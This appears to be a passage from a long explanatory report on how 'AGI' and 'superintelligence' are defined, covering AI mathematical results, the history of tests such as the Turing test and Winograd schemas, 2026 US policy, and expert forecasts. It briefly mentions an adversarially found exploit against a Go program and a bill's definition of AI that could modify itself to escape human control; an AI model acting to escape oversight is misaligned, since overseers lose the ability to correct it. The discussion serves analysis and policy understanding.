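There is a strong case that these proofs show AI to be superhuman at mathematics in speed. But if all 10,000 agents ran for the whole 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. That looks more like a large institute beating a small team than one genius beating another. The small team, Buckmaster and Alpöge, was also close to a proof. They had solved a related problem with the help of AI, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour about their work. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about their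 approach than it has admitted, which OpenAI denies. Alpöge chose the approach for the Riemann proof, so that proof shows what a mathematician and an AI can do together.

### Do many superhuman abilities add up to ASI?

The same Navier–Stokes result shows how uneven these systems are, since the system was far better than people at finding a proof but worse at explaining it. Mathematicians told NPR that the paper was virtually unreadable, and Gómez-Serrano complained that it didn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. A good doctoral student could have made that distinction.

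Go programs had been beating the best professionals for years when, in 2023, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 games out of 15 against one of the strongest programs. He used a tactic that researchers had found by training another program to look for weaknesses. A human opponent would have spotted it easily. A system can therefore be superhuman on average and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit.

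Under the definitions that require superiority in "all" or "virtually all" fields, such a system isn't ASI, however many fields it leads. This breadth matters because most important work needs several abilities at once. An AI that designed excellent drugs but couldn't run a clinical trial would still need people to run it. A bundle of separate superhuman programs doesn't help either, since none of them can decide what to do next.

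A counterargument is that a few abilities may be enough to produce the rest. Good defined his machine as better than people at everything, but his conclusion that it would design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion" depends only on its ability to design machines. A system that was superhuman at AI research and mediocre at poetry might soon build a successor that was good at both. This is a reason to monitor systems' ability to do AI research, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their safety frameworks, but it doesn't make the first system superintelligent.

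### "Super Intelligence" in law and diplomacy

In U.S. government documents, superintelligence now has an official meaning that doesn't involve any comparison with humans. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. The definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.

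Trump said the new name reflected what the technology could do, but he seems to have chosen it mainly for its sound. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes him saying "the word super is the best word of all". The order gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition, which only Congress could adopt. It doesn't specify whether the proposal will be made public.

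The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, commits the companies to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Neither Arnold & Porter nor IANS quotes a definition of superintelligence from it. The commitments cover companies that train and deploy "frontier models", so they apply whether or not any model is superintelligent.

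Four days before the order, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments are unlikely to have agreed on a threshold, given that they use different names for the talks.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work by itself for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed human performance across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Most researchers would call a system that only matches people in most fields AGI. The bill therefore requires less ability than Good's or Bostrom's definition, but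 it adds a condition about control.

A treaty banning superintelligence would face a harder measurement problem, because inspectors can't test a system that nobody is allowed to build. The treaty would have to limit something earlier in development, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

### A higher standard or a new name?

Companies began to prefer the term "superintelligence" around the time they were losing interest in "AGI". Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was now aiming for superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". Mark Zuckerberg told investors that July that he wanted to build "personal superintelligence for everyone in the world".

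It is hard to find a higher standard behind Meta's use of "superintelligence". The phrase "surpasses human intelligence" gives no comparison group, margin or range of tasks, which makes it looser than most definitions of AGI. Zuckerberg's argument for personal superintelligence, as CBS News quotes it, is about helping individuals reach their potential and pursue their interests, which an assistant could do without outperforming anybody. Caporal found that Meta was the only one of 515 large American companies to use "AGI", "superintelligence" or a similar term in an annual report. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reports that Trump has said the Securities and Exchange Commission will make "super intelligence" mandatory, though the regulator hasn't given details. If the term became mandatory, the 437 companies whose 2026 reports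 mention AI would all have to use it, and investors could no longer tell from the word alone which of them meant something beyond ordinary AI.

OpenAI more plausibly meant something harder than AGI, because Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived while the company was still aiming beyond it. That implies a system can be AGI without being superintelligent. But OpenAI hasn't published a test that would show when a system has moved from AGI to superintelligence. Its Navier–Stokes announcement, about a model it called significantly more capable than Astra, still ended with the old promise to make sure that AGI benefits everyone.

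## Tests that machines passed, and whether dropping them was justified

Since the 1950s, researchers and journalists have named several feats that they said would show that a machine was thinking. Machines later performed them, and most people decided that the feats didn't show thinking after all. Whether this was moving the goalposts depends on what particular people had claimed before each test and why they changed their minds.

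### Chess and Go

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took 39. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined around 200 million positions a second, beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Deep Blue could only play chess, and IBM said on its website that the machine did not use artificial intelligence.

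The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter publicly changed his mind about whether chess requires general intelligence. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be a program "of general intelligence", which might get bored and ask to talk about poetry instead. After Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in February 1996, Hofstadter told the New York Times, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He still thought Kasparov was a deep thinker, but that the machine played in a different way, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

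After Deep Blue's victory, attention moved to Go, which has far too many possible moves for the kind of search Deep Blue used. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times in July 1997, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go." The reporter added that a win over a human champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing". In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It had learned from records of human games and from playing against itself, but it couldn't play chess.

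*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) says that AI researchers did not believe chess and Go to be essential to building an intelligent agent, since most people play them badly and are no less intelligent for it. That is a good reason not to use either game as a test of intelligence, but the paper is wrong about what researchers believed. Newell, Shaw and Simon had thought that chess was central to human thought, and Hofstadter had expected a champion program to be generally intelligent. Some people did stop treating chess as a test of intelligence after Deep Blue, and they were right to do so.

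### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He predicted that in about 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questioning. He did not offer the test as a definition of intelligence, and he accepted that a machine might think but fail the test because it thought so differently from a person.

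In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges at an event in London by pretending to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose age and imperfect English excused its mistakes. This met Turing's figure of 30 percent, but hardly any researchers took the result seriously.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego have run much more careful experiments. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes a public online game in which each player talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) repeated this format under controlled conditions. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used a harder format, in which each interrogator spent five minutes chatting with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to choose which was the person.

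| Experiment | Machine judged human | ELIZA judged human | People judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one partner | 49.7% (GPT-4) | 22% | 66% |
| 2024, one partner | 54% (GPT-4) | 22% | 67% |
| 2025, person and machine together | 73% (GPT-4.5 with a persona) | 23% | 27% (when paired with that version of GPT-4.5) |

ELIZA is a simple chatbot from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. In the 2025 experiment, Meta's LLaMa 3.1 scored 56 per cent, which was not significantly different from chance. The two successful models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, had instructions to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 scored 36 per cent and LLaMa 38.

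The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without giving the model any new knowledge or reasoning ability. GPT-4o, without a persona, scored 21 per cent, slightly below ELIZA, although it could write software and ELIZA couldn't follow a conversation. A test that ranks those two about equally is not measuring general intelligence. Jones and Bergen accordingly describe it as a test of how humanlike a system seems.

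They held this view before the 2025 result. In their 2023 paper, when GPT-4 was still well behind people, they acknowledged the test's "known limitations as a test of intelligence". They also found that players relied mainly on linguistic style (35 per cent of decisions) and on social and emotional traits (27 per cent).

### Winograd schemas

In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque published the Winograd Schema Challenge, which he designed as a replacement for the Turing test that would be easier to mark and harder to cheat. Its problems come in pairs that differ by a word or two. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators.

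The program sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A crude rule such as "pick the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right about one and wrong about the other, and scores 50 per cent on average. Levesque and his colleagues wanted a test that only a program with common sense could pass, so they also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve by knowing which words often appear together. They rejected one about a racing car going "fast" for this reason.

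The challenge's official page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, presents failure as proof of serious gaps in a program's understanding, which doesn't imply that a program without such gaps must be intelligent. But Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original problems, said in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2015) that if statistical methods were enough to work out what pronouns refer to, he was "ready to believe that they suffice for intelligence generally", although he thought this extremely unlikely.

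At a 2016 contest, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original problems, 57.1 per cent, to 2018. Another system scored 72.5 per cent in May 2019, and that November a language model trained on similar problems reached 90.1 per cent. WinoGrande, a larger set of about 44,000 problems, was meant to be harder to exploit, but a system soon scored 91.2 per cent on it.

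In 2022, Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, concluded that solving these problems was no substitute for common sense, "let alone for intelligence". They admitted that they had wrongly assumed a machine would need the same knowledge as a person to find the answer. The problems also covered a narrow range. Only one involved reasoning about what somebody else believes, and they hardly touched on crafts or farming.

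Other researchers had warned them. In February 2011 Hofstadter emailed Davis to predict that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no understanding. The AI researcher Craig Boutilier asked the challenge's designers in 2012 whether a pass alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. Ed Hovy, a specialist in language technology, thought the challenge was the sort of problem a smart graduate student could solve. Vid Kocijan, the lead author of the 2022 paper, produced the 72.5 per cent score as a graduate student.

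Davis moved the goalposts, and the 2022 paper makes his old position look worse than it was. The 2019 program was certainly not intelligent, since it could do little besides this kind of exercise. But his 2015 statement was about statistical methods in general, and descendants of those methods now write software and prove theorems. They also use training techniques that the 2019 program didn't, so their success doesn't completely vindicate him. Even so, the 2015 statement has held up better than the later verdict as a prediction of where the methods would lead.

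### Professional exams

OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, and put this in about the top tenth of candidates. The researcher Eric Martínez later found the ranking too generous, because it seemed to come from a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing it. He estimated that GPT-4 ranked no higher than the 69th percentile overall among July's candidates, and around the 48th on the essays.

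There is no well-known earlier claim that passing the bar exam would prove a machine generally intelligent. Goertzel had suggested a test in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree, but that would take years of lectures, coursework and dealing with other students. OpenAI's own announcement described GPT-4 as less capable than humans in many real-world situations. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that answering bar exam questions isn't a lawyer's job, and they didn't have to withdraw any earlier standard to make that objection.

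The November 2025 Scientific American article *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* lists passing the bar exam among the achievements that would have stunned people in the 1990s but caused little fuss when they happened. That is probably true, but people can be astonished by a feat without having agreed that it would settle whether machines are intelligent.

### The AI effect and AI-complete problems

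The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as an "odd paradox". A well-known version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", is attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Hofstadter popularised that line in the same 1979 book as his prediction about chess.

Sometimes the AI effect only changes a label. Engineers once treated reading printed text as a central problem of AI, but people scanning receipts today call it software. The effect matters more when people conclude that a task never needed intelligence. The computer scientist Michael Kearns has suggested that people do this to keep a special place for humans. Scientists faced a similar choice in 1960, when Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees making tools. Her mentor Louis Leakey replied that scientists would have to redefine tools, redefine man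 or accept chimpanzees as humans.

People may think less of a task because they have learned something true about it, and not only out of wounded pride. Before Deep Blue, nobody could be sure that fast search would be enough to beat a chess champion.

Researchers in the 1980s called a problem "AI-complete" if they thought only a generally intelligent system could solve it. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with the "NP-complete" problems of computer science, where a fast method for solving any one would give a fast method for solving all the others.

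Translation was a popular candidate for a test of general intelligence. To translate "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" into French, a translator must know which object is too big, because "trophy" is masculine, "suitcase" is feminine, and the pronoun has to match. A perfect translator would therefore have to resolve ambiguities like this one, known as Winograd problems, and might need almost any fact about the world to do so.

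Mathematicians prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to convert other problems into it, but nobody knows how to convert legal advice into chess positions. People who call a task AI-complete usually believe, without such a proof, that it has no shortcut, as Hofstadter did about chess in 1979. If a machine then does the task, either the machine is general or a shortcut existed, and the success alone doesn't show which.

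Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas argues language is "AGI-complete" because predicting the next word of a text takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Some patients who lose their language after brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, which seems to contradict this, but Agüera y Arcas answers that language models do not separate language from reasoning in this way. If he is right, testers can learn much more about a machine from its mastery of language than they could from its mastery of chess.

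### When a pass stops being evidence

A test provides evidence of generality only if narrow methods tend to fail it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 machines are general and the rest use narrow methods. If 95 per cent of the general machines and 5 per cent of the narrow ones pass a test, 95 general and 45 narrow machines pass. A machine that passes therefore has a 68 per cent chance of being general (95 out of 140), up from 10 per cent before the test.

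Researchers then discover a narrow method that passes 90 per cent of the time. Now 95 general machines and 810 narrow ones pass, so a passing machine has only about a 10 per cent chance of being general (95 out of 905). Someone who stops treating a pass as impressive has learned something about the test and has not changed the meaning of "general".

Testers can still learn something from a failure, but less than they used to. A machine that fails has a 0.6 per cent chance of being general under the first set of numbers, and about a 5 per cent chance under the second. Similarly, a modern system that did badly on the Winograd problems would still have something wrong with it, even though doing well on them proves little.

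The difficult step is finding out how often narrow methods pass. To call a test easy because a machine passed it, a critic needs separate evidence that the machine is narrow, not just the assumption that machines aren't intelligent. That evidence was easy to find for Deep Blue, which could not play draughts or read a newspaper. It is much harder to find for a language model that can pass all these tests except the ones that need a champion's skill at a board game.

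### Standards that can never be met

People who complain about moving goalposts have a serious argument: if critics raise the standard every time a machine meets it, no machine can ever pass, and "not intelligent" stops being a conclusion from evidence. A Scientific American article quotes a friend of its author who thinks that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. People in 1995 never promised to accept that judgment, but critics today should explain what has been learned since then that would have changed those people's minds.

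In the first example, a machine has a 14 per cent chance of passing and an 86 per cent chance of failing. Passing raises the chance that it is general from 10 to 68 per cent, and failing lowers it to 0.6 per cent. The average of the two revised estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the original 10 per cent. This is true of any test, because a reasonable person can't expect a test to move her opinion in one direction only. A critic who knows that a pass wouldn't raise her estimate should therefore not treat a failure as evidence either, and she should say before the test that neither result would change her estimate.

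Discarded tests can also be strong evidence of generality when combined. If a machine has a 10 per cent chance of being general, and a general machine is only 1.5 times as likely as a narrow one to pass each of ten tests, passing one test raises that chance to 14 per cent. If the results are independent of each other, passing all ten multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raises the chance to 86 per cent. It is therefore reasonable to drop each test separately and still be impressed by a single system that passes them all.

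The results are unlikely to be fully independent. Training on much of the internet covers law, small talk and pronouns, so one narrow method could pass many tests at once. If it could pass all ten, they would count as only one test and the chance would stay at 14 per cent. Much of the disagreement about current models is about where the chance lies between these two figures.

### The case that AGI is already here

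Four researchers at UC San Diego made a cumulative argument of this kind in *Nature* in February 2026, concluding that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. The four are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests) and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy.

As Erika Johnson explains in an article for the university, they start from how people judge one another. Nobody tests a colleague for general intelligence with a single decisive exam. People look for ability in many subjects, at more than a superficial level, and become more confident as the evidence gets more demanding. Chen and colleagues describe three tiers:

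- *Turing-test level:* basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- *Expert level:* a gold medal at an olympiad, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- *Superhuman level:* revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They think leading models have met the first two. The third can't be necessary, because very few people reach it. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

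They reject several other requirements by asking whether people would meet them. People have false memories, so a model that makes things up can still be intelligent. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody doubted his intelligence. A machine needn't master every subject, because no human has. They also separate intelligence from profit, speed and efficiency, which they think companies have wrongly added to the standard.

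This approach exposes double standards well, but some of its comparisons overlook relevant differences. People do misremember, but a lawyer who regularly invented court cases would soon lose their job. A fair comparison of errors has to consider how often they happen and whether the person or machine notices them. Hawking also learned a great deal after his diagnosis, whereas a standard language model's internal settings don't change after training.

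The timing of the second tier is also awkward, because AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, seven months before Chen and colleagues listed it. Their standard may still be the right one, but they wrote it knowing that machines could already meet part of it. People criticise sceptics for raising the bar in response to what machines can do, and choosing a bar that machines have already partly met is the same fault in the opposite direction.

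Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues confuse performance on tests with flexibility in the real world. They point out that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they haven't seen before, without anything like a human concept of a person.

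Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which language models often gave the same ratings as people for the reliability of news sources. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back, while the models remained confident. This weakness is specific and matters in practice. It also undermines the claim that behaviour can't reveal such differences, because the researchers found it by looking at behaviour. A better test could measure whether a system becomes less confident when the evidence is weak.

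Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a forecast that AI will add no more than 0.66 per cent to productivity over ten years, but slow adoption could keep the gain that small even if the models are very capable. They also dismiss AI's mathematical results as solutions to isolated and sometimes obscure problems, reached by recombining known techniques. That was a fair description in early 2026, but the Navier–Stokes problem is hard to call obscure, whatever one thinks of the proof's style.

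Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and language models as comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce intelligent behaviour, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. He argues that this mechanism explains what a model does, so there is no need to also invoke intelligence. He would accept that a system is AGI only with evidence that the known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour.

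No machine could satisfy that condition, because its behaviour always results from its mechanism, however intelligent it is. The condition would also mean that humans no longer counted as intelligent if neuroscientists explained the brain completely. Moreover, knowing that engineers trained a model to predict tokens doesn't explain how it solves a particular equation. Leon Bergen admits in Johnson's article that researchers do not understand why these systems turned out so capable.

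*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, objects more to the question than to the answer. It criticizes Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same, and treats human-level intelligence as a mix of abilities, so that the answer is both yes and no. This won't satisfy anyone who wants a single verdict, but it fairly describes a system that can win olympiad medals and yet fail to detect when it is guessing.

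### Lowering the bar

AI researchers used to redraw the line between people and machines after each advance to keep the two apart, as Musser describes it, while companies now try to erase that line. Gary Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, written around the start of 2025, accuses them and their supporters of lowering the standard in four ways:

- They define AGI by the share of valuable work that machines can do.
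- They define it by profit.
- They adjust the definition to fit whatever current models can do.
- They write whole essays about AGI without defining it.

The dates don't support the first charge. Marcus contrasts economic definitions with OpenAI's February 2023 description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and writes that there has been "mission creep ever since". But the economic definition in OpenAI's Charter dates from 2018. OpenAI had been using both, so it didn't replace the harder standard with an easier one after 2023. Marcus has a stronger case that economic definitions depart from what Goertzel and Legg meant by AGI.

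His example for the third charge is Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig. They argued that the models of the time were already general and would only get better. They compared them with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people remember as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later ones far surpassed it. Marcus answered that the models couldn't reliably write a biography without inventing facts, or play good chess without making illegal moves.

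These examples show that the models were unreliable, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could accept. Their essay separates generality from ability, as Wang and Goertzel did in 2007. The essay lowers the bar for readers who thought "AGI" included human-level skill, but for others it applies an old meaning.

The fourth charge is the strongest, and Huang's and Brockman's announcements in September 2026 have added to the evidence for it. When someone announces AGI without defining it, nobody can show that they later changed the definition.

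Marcus insists that his goalposts haven't moved. Since May 2023 he has kept the same definition of AGI, whose wording he agreed with Goertzel and Legg. It describes intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. But this definition is easy to keep because it is so vague that two people can apply it to the same machine and disagree. His concrete tests have changed a little, because his bet with Brundage left out the physical tasks on his earlier lists.

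### Disagreement without cheating

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, blames neither side and argues that people disagree more as they approach a vague boundary, even if everybody's standard stays the same. For example, passengers on a drive from Edinburgh to London all agree at Newcastle that they haven't arrived. On the outskirts, one says they are in London when they cross the M25 motorway, and another waits until she can see the Thames.

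Sceptics with different standards can seem to be moving the goalposts even when none of them is. Suppose five people would call a system AGI when it reached 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95 respectively on some scale of ability. At 20, they all say no. At 75, two say yes and three say no. At 92, only the last person still objects. Someone who listens only to the objectors hears the lowest standard among them rise from 60 to 95, because the people with lower standards have stopped objecting.

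Finding out whether anyone has moved the goalposts therefore requires following the same person over time. Hofstadter and Davis did change their standards. A complaint that "the sceptics" or "the field" keep changing theirs is much weaker unless it names somebody who did. Irving's explanation covers people who set different thresholds on the same scale, but not people who use different scales, such as profit and learning speed.

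### How to recognise an honest revision

A revision is easier to trust if somebody gave the reason for it before a machine passed the test. Jones and Bergen had done this by 2023, and ARC Prize announced, long before systems mastered its first sets of puzzles, that it would replace them. Revising a test without early warning doesn't prove bad faith, because some flaws become visible only when a machine exploits them. Hofstadter gave no warning about chess in 1979, but he made up for it by openly admitting that he had changed his mind.

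The critic should also name a failure that the old test missed. "It doesn't really understand" is too vague, but others can check a claim like "it stays confident when the evidence conflicts". The failure has to be one that most people don't share, or the new standard will exclude them too.

Finally, it must be possible for a machine to pass the new test. WinoGrande met this condition, since its makers soon found that a machine could pass it. The bet between Marcus and Brundage also meets it, even though several of its tasks are very hard. Vannacci's requirement doesn't, because no result could satisfy it.

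People who think AGI has arrived should similarly be able to point to a standard they held before machines met it, and to say what kind of failure would make them withdraw the claim. OpenAI can point to its Charter as the standard, but it cannot say what failure would change its position. Chen and colleagues could do so by stating how often, compared with an educated adult, a model can invent facts and still count as generally intelligent.

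## How the definition changes a forecast or a contract

People use the term "AGI" in forecasts and contracts, so its definition has practical effects even when nobody is changing it. Two survey questions that sound almost identical have produced forecasts more than 50 years apart. For several years, the definition also determined when Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology.

### Every task or every occupation

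AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks a randomly chosen group of them about "high-level machine intelligence". In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, this means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it.

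The others answer questions about the "full automation of labour", the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Every task (50% chance by) | Every occupation (50% chance by) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

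The latest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

The gap makes little sense if people take the definitions literally. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts also assigned the questions at random, so one group is unlikely to have happened to be much more optimistic than the other.

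Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, in a report that language models primarily drafted and the researchers checked and revised. But the definition depends only on what machines people *could* build. Some respondents may have had deployment in mind, but nobody asked them.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, doesn't establish the cause, but it describes two other differences between the questions that may have contributed. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to estimate when machines could do several particular jobs. Thinking about what a surgeon does, for example, may have made them less willing to believe that machines would soon do every job.

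Researchers surveyed in 2022 expected to wait 37 years for machines that could do every task and 142 years for machines that could do every occupation. The expected waits fell to 24 and 93 years in the 2023 survey, and to 18 and 74 years in the 2024 survey. Both dates moved forward a lot, and the gap between them shrank from 105 years to 56, but the difference in wording changed the expected wait by a factor of about four in all three surveys.

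The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is smaller for the early dates that matter most to someone planning for a surprise. In 2023, the combined forecast reached a 10 per cent chance in 2027 for tasks and ten years later, in 2037, for occupations.

The wording of the question can also change a forecast, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asks some people for the year when the chance of meeting the definition will reach 50 per cent, and others for the chance of meeting it by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in wording can move a forecast by 10 to 15 years, so the estimate of 2042 is much less precise than it looks. The estimate is also old, since the researchers answered in December 2024. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies,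 which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to draw up its list.

### Six forecasts of human-level AI

Other forecasters have used definitions that differ more obviously.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system meets the four "weakly general" criteria, including an exam and an Atari game | August 2028 |
| Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, October 2026 | A system does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including some it wasn't trained for | 2029–2031 |
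| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system meets the four harder criteria, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most of a panel agrees that a commercial system outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
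| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2098 |

The Cybernews definition is the loosest. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article on the poll, reports that 22.3 per cent of the researchers thought AGI already existed. Another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five years, which puts the median answer in the three-to-five-year range. The poll was small and online, and the third of respondents who gave later dates, or none, might have answered quite differently if asked about a particular test.

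The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, economists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (judged by 2025 performance) on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
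- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is easier to meet than high-level machine intelligence in most respects. It leaves out physical work, allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks, and lets it cost more than a person. It is harder in two respects, since it compares AI with better workers and requires the system to be on sale. Its forecast date is eight years later, although one would expect it to be earlier.

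The difference in wording can't explain that. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, while AI Impacts surveys people who publish at AI conferences, and the two groups may disagree about AI. A table of forecasts from different sources can't show how much difference the definitions make. The random assignment in AI Impacts' surveys gives much better evidence of that.

The panel's median date of 2050 also assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. On that assumption, the chance of AGI is 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of 40 per cent by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8), in about 2057. That is about seven years later than the date in newspaper reports that "experts expect AGI by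 2050". The overall figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The panellists estimated the chance that more than half the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, so someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will argue about it until 2045 should answer 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute had trouble with a similar question in 2025. It had asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and presented the average answer of 23 per cent as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected 23 per cent of colleagues to choose "rapid progress", would have given the same answer. The Institute reworded its report after readers pointed this out.

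A footnote in its 2026 article gives a second definition of AGI, as a commercial system that exceeds "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best human is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and the footnote doesn't mention cost. People who quote the 2050 date could easily attach the wrong definition to it.

### Why Metaculus's date moved back

In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median forecast of 19 April 2027. The median moved to 17 October 2027 by October 2025 and to 23 August 2028 by July 2026, so it slipped 16 months in less than a year while models improved quickly. A Manifold page records an earlier median date of 18 October 2025, which has already passed.

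The figures suggest that the forecast moved later without forecasters becoming more pessimistic about AI. A forecast of this kind moves later whenever time passes and the event doesn't happen. Suppose you think a bus is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 20 minutes. Your median forecast is a 10-minute wait. If 10 minutes pass and the bus hasn't come, your median for the total wait becomes 15 minutes, even though your original assumption hasn't changed.

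The August 2025 forecast gave a 25 per cent chance of weakly general AI by 9 January 2026, 50 per cent by 19 April 2027 and 75 per cent by 5 June 2030. If the chance rises evenly between these dates, the forecast implied about a 36 per cent chance by 26 July 2026. That date passed without the question being settled, which leaves the other 64 per cent. Half of 64 is 32, so the new median should be where the old forecast reached 68 per cent (36 + 32), in the middle of 2029.

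Forecasters moved to August 2028, nearly a year earlier than that. Waiting alone more than explains the delay, and the earlier date looks like increased optimism. The calculation is rough, since the chance doesn't rise evenly and some of the roughly 1,800 forecasters may not have updated their answers for years. But a forecast with a more realistic shape also gives a date in 2029.

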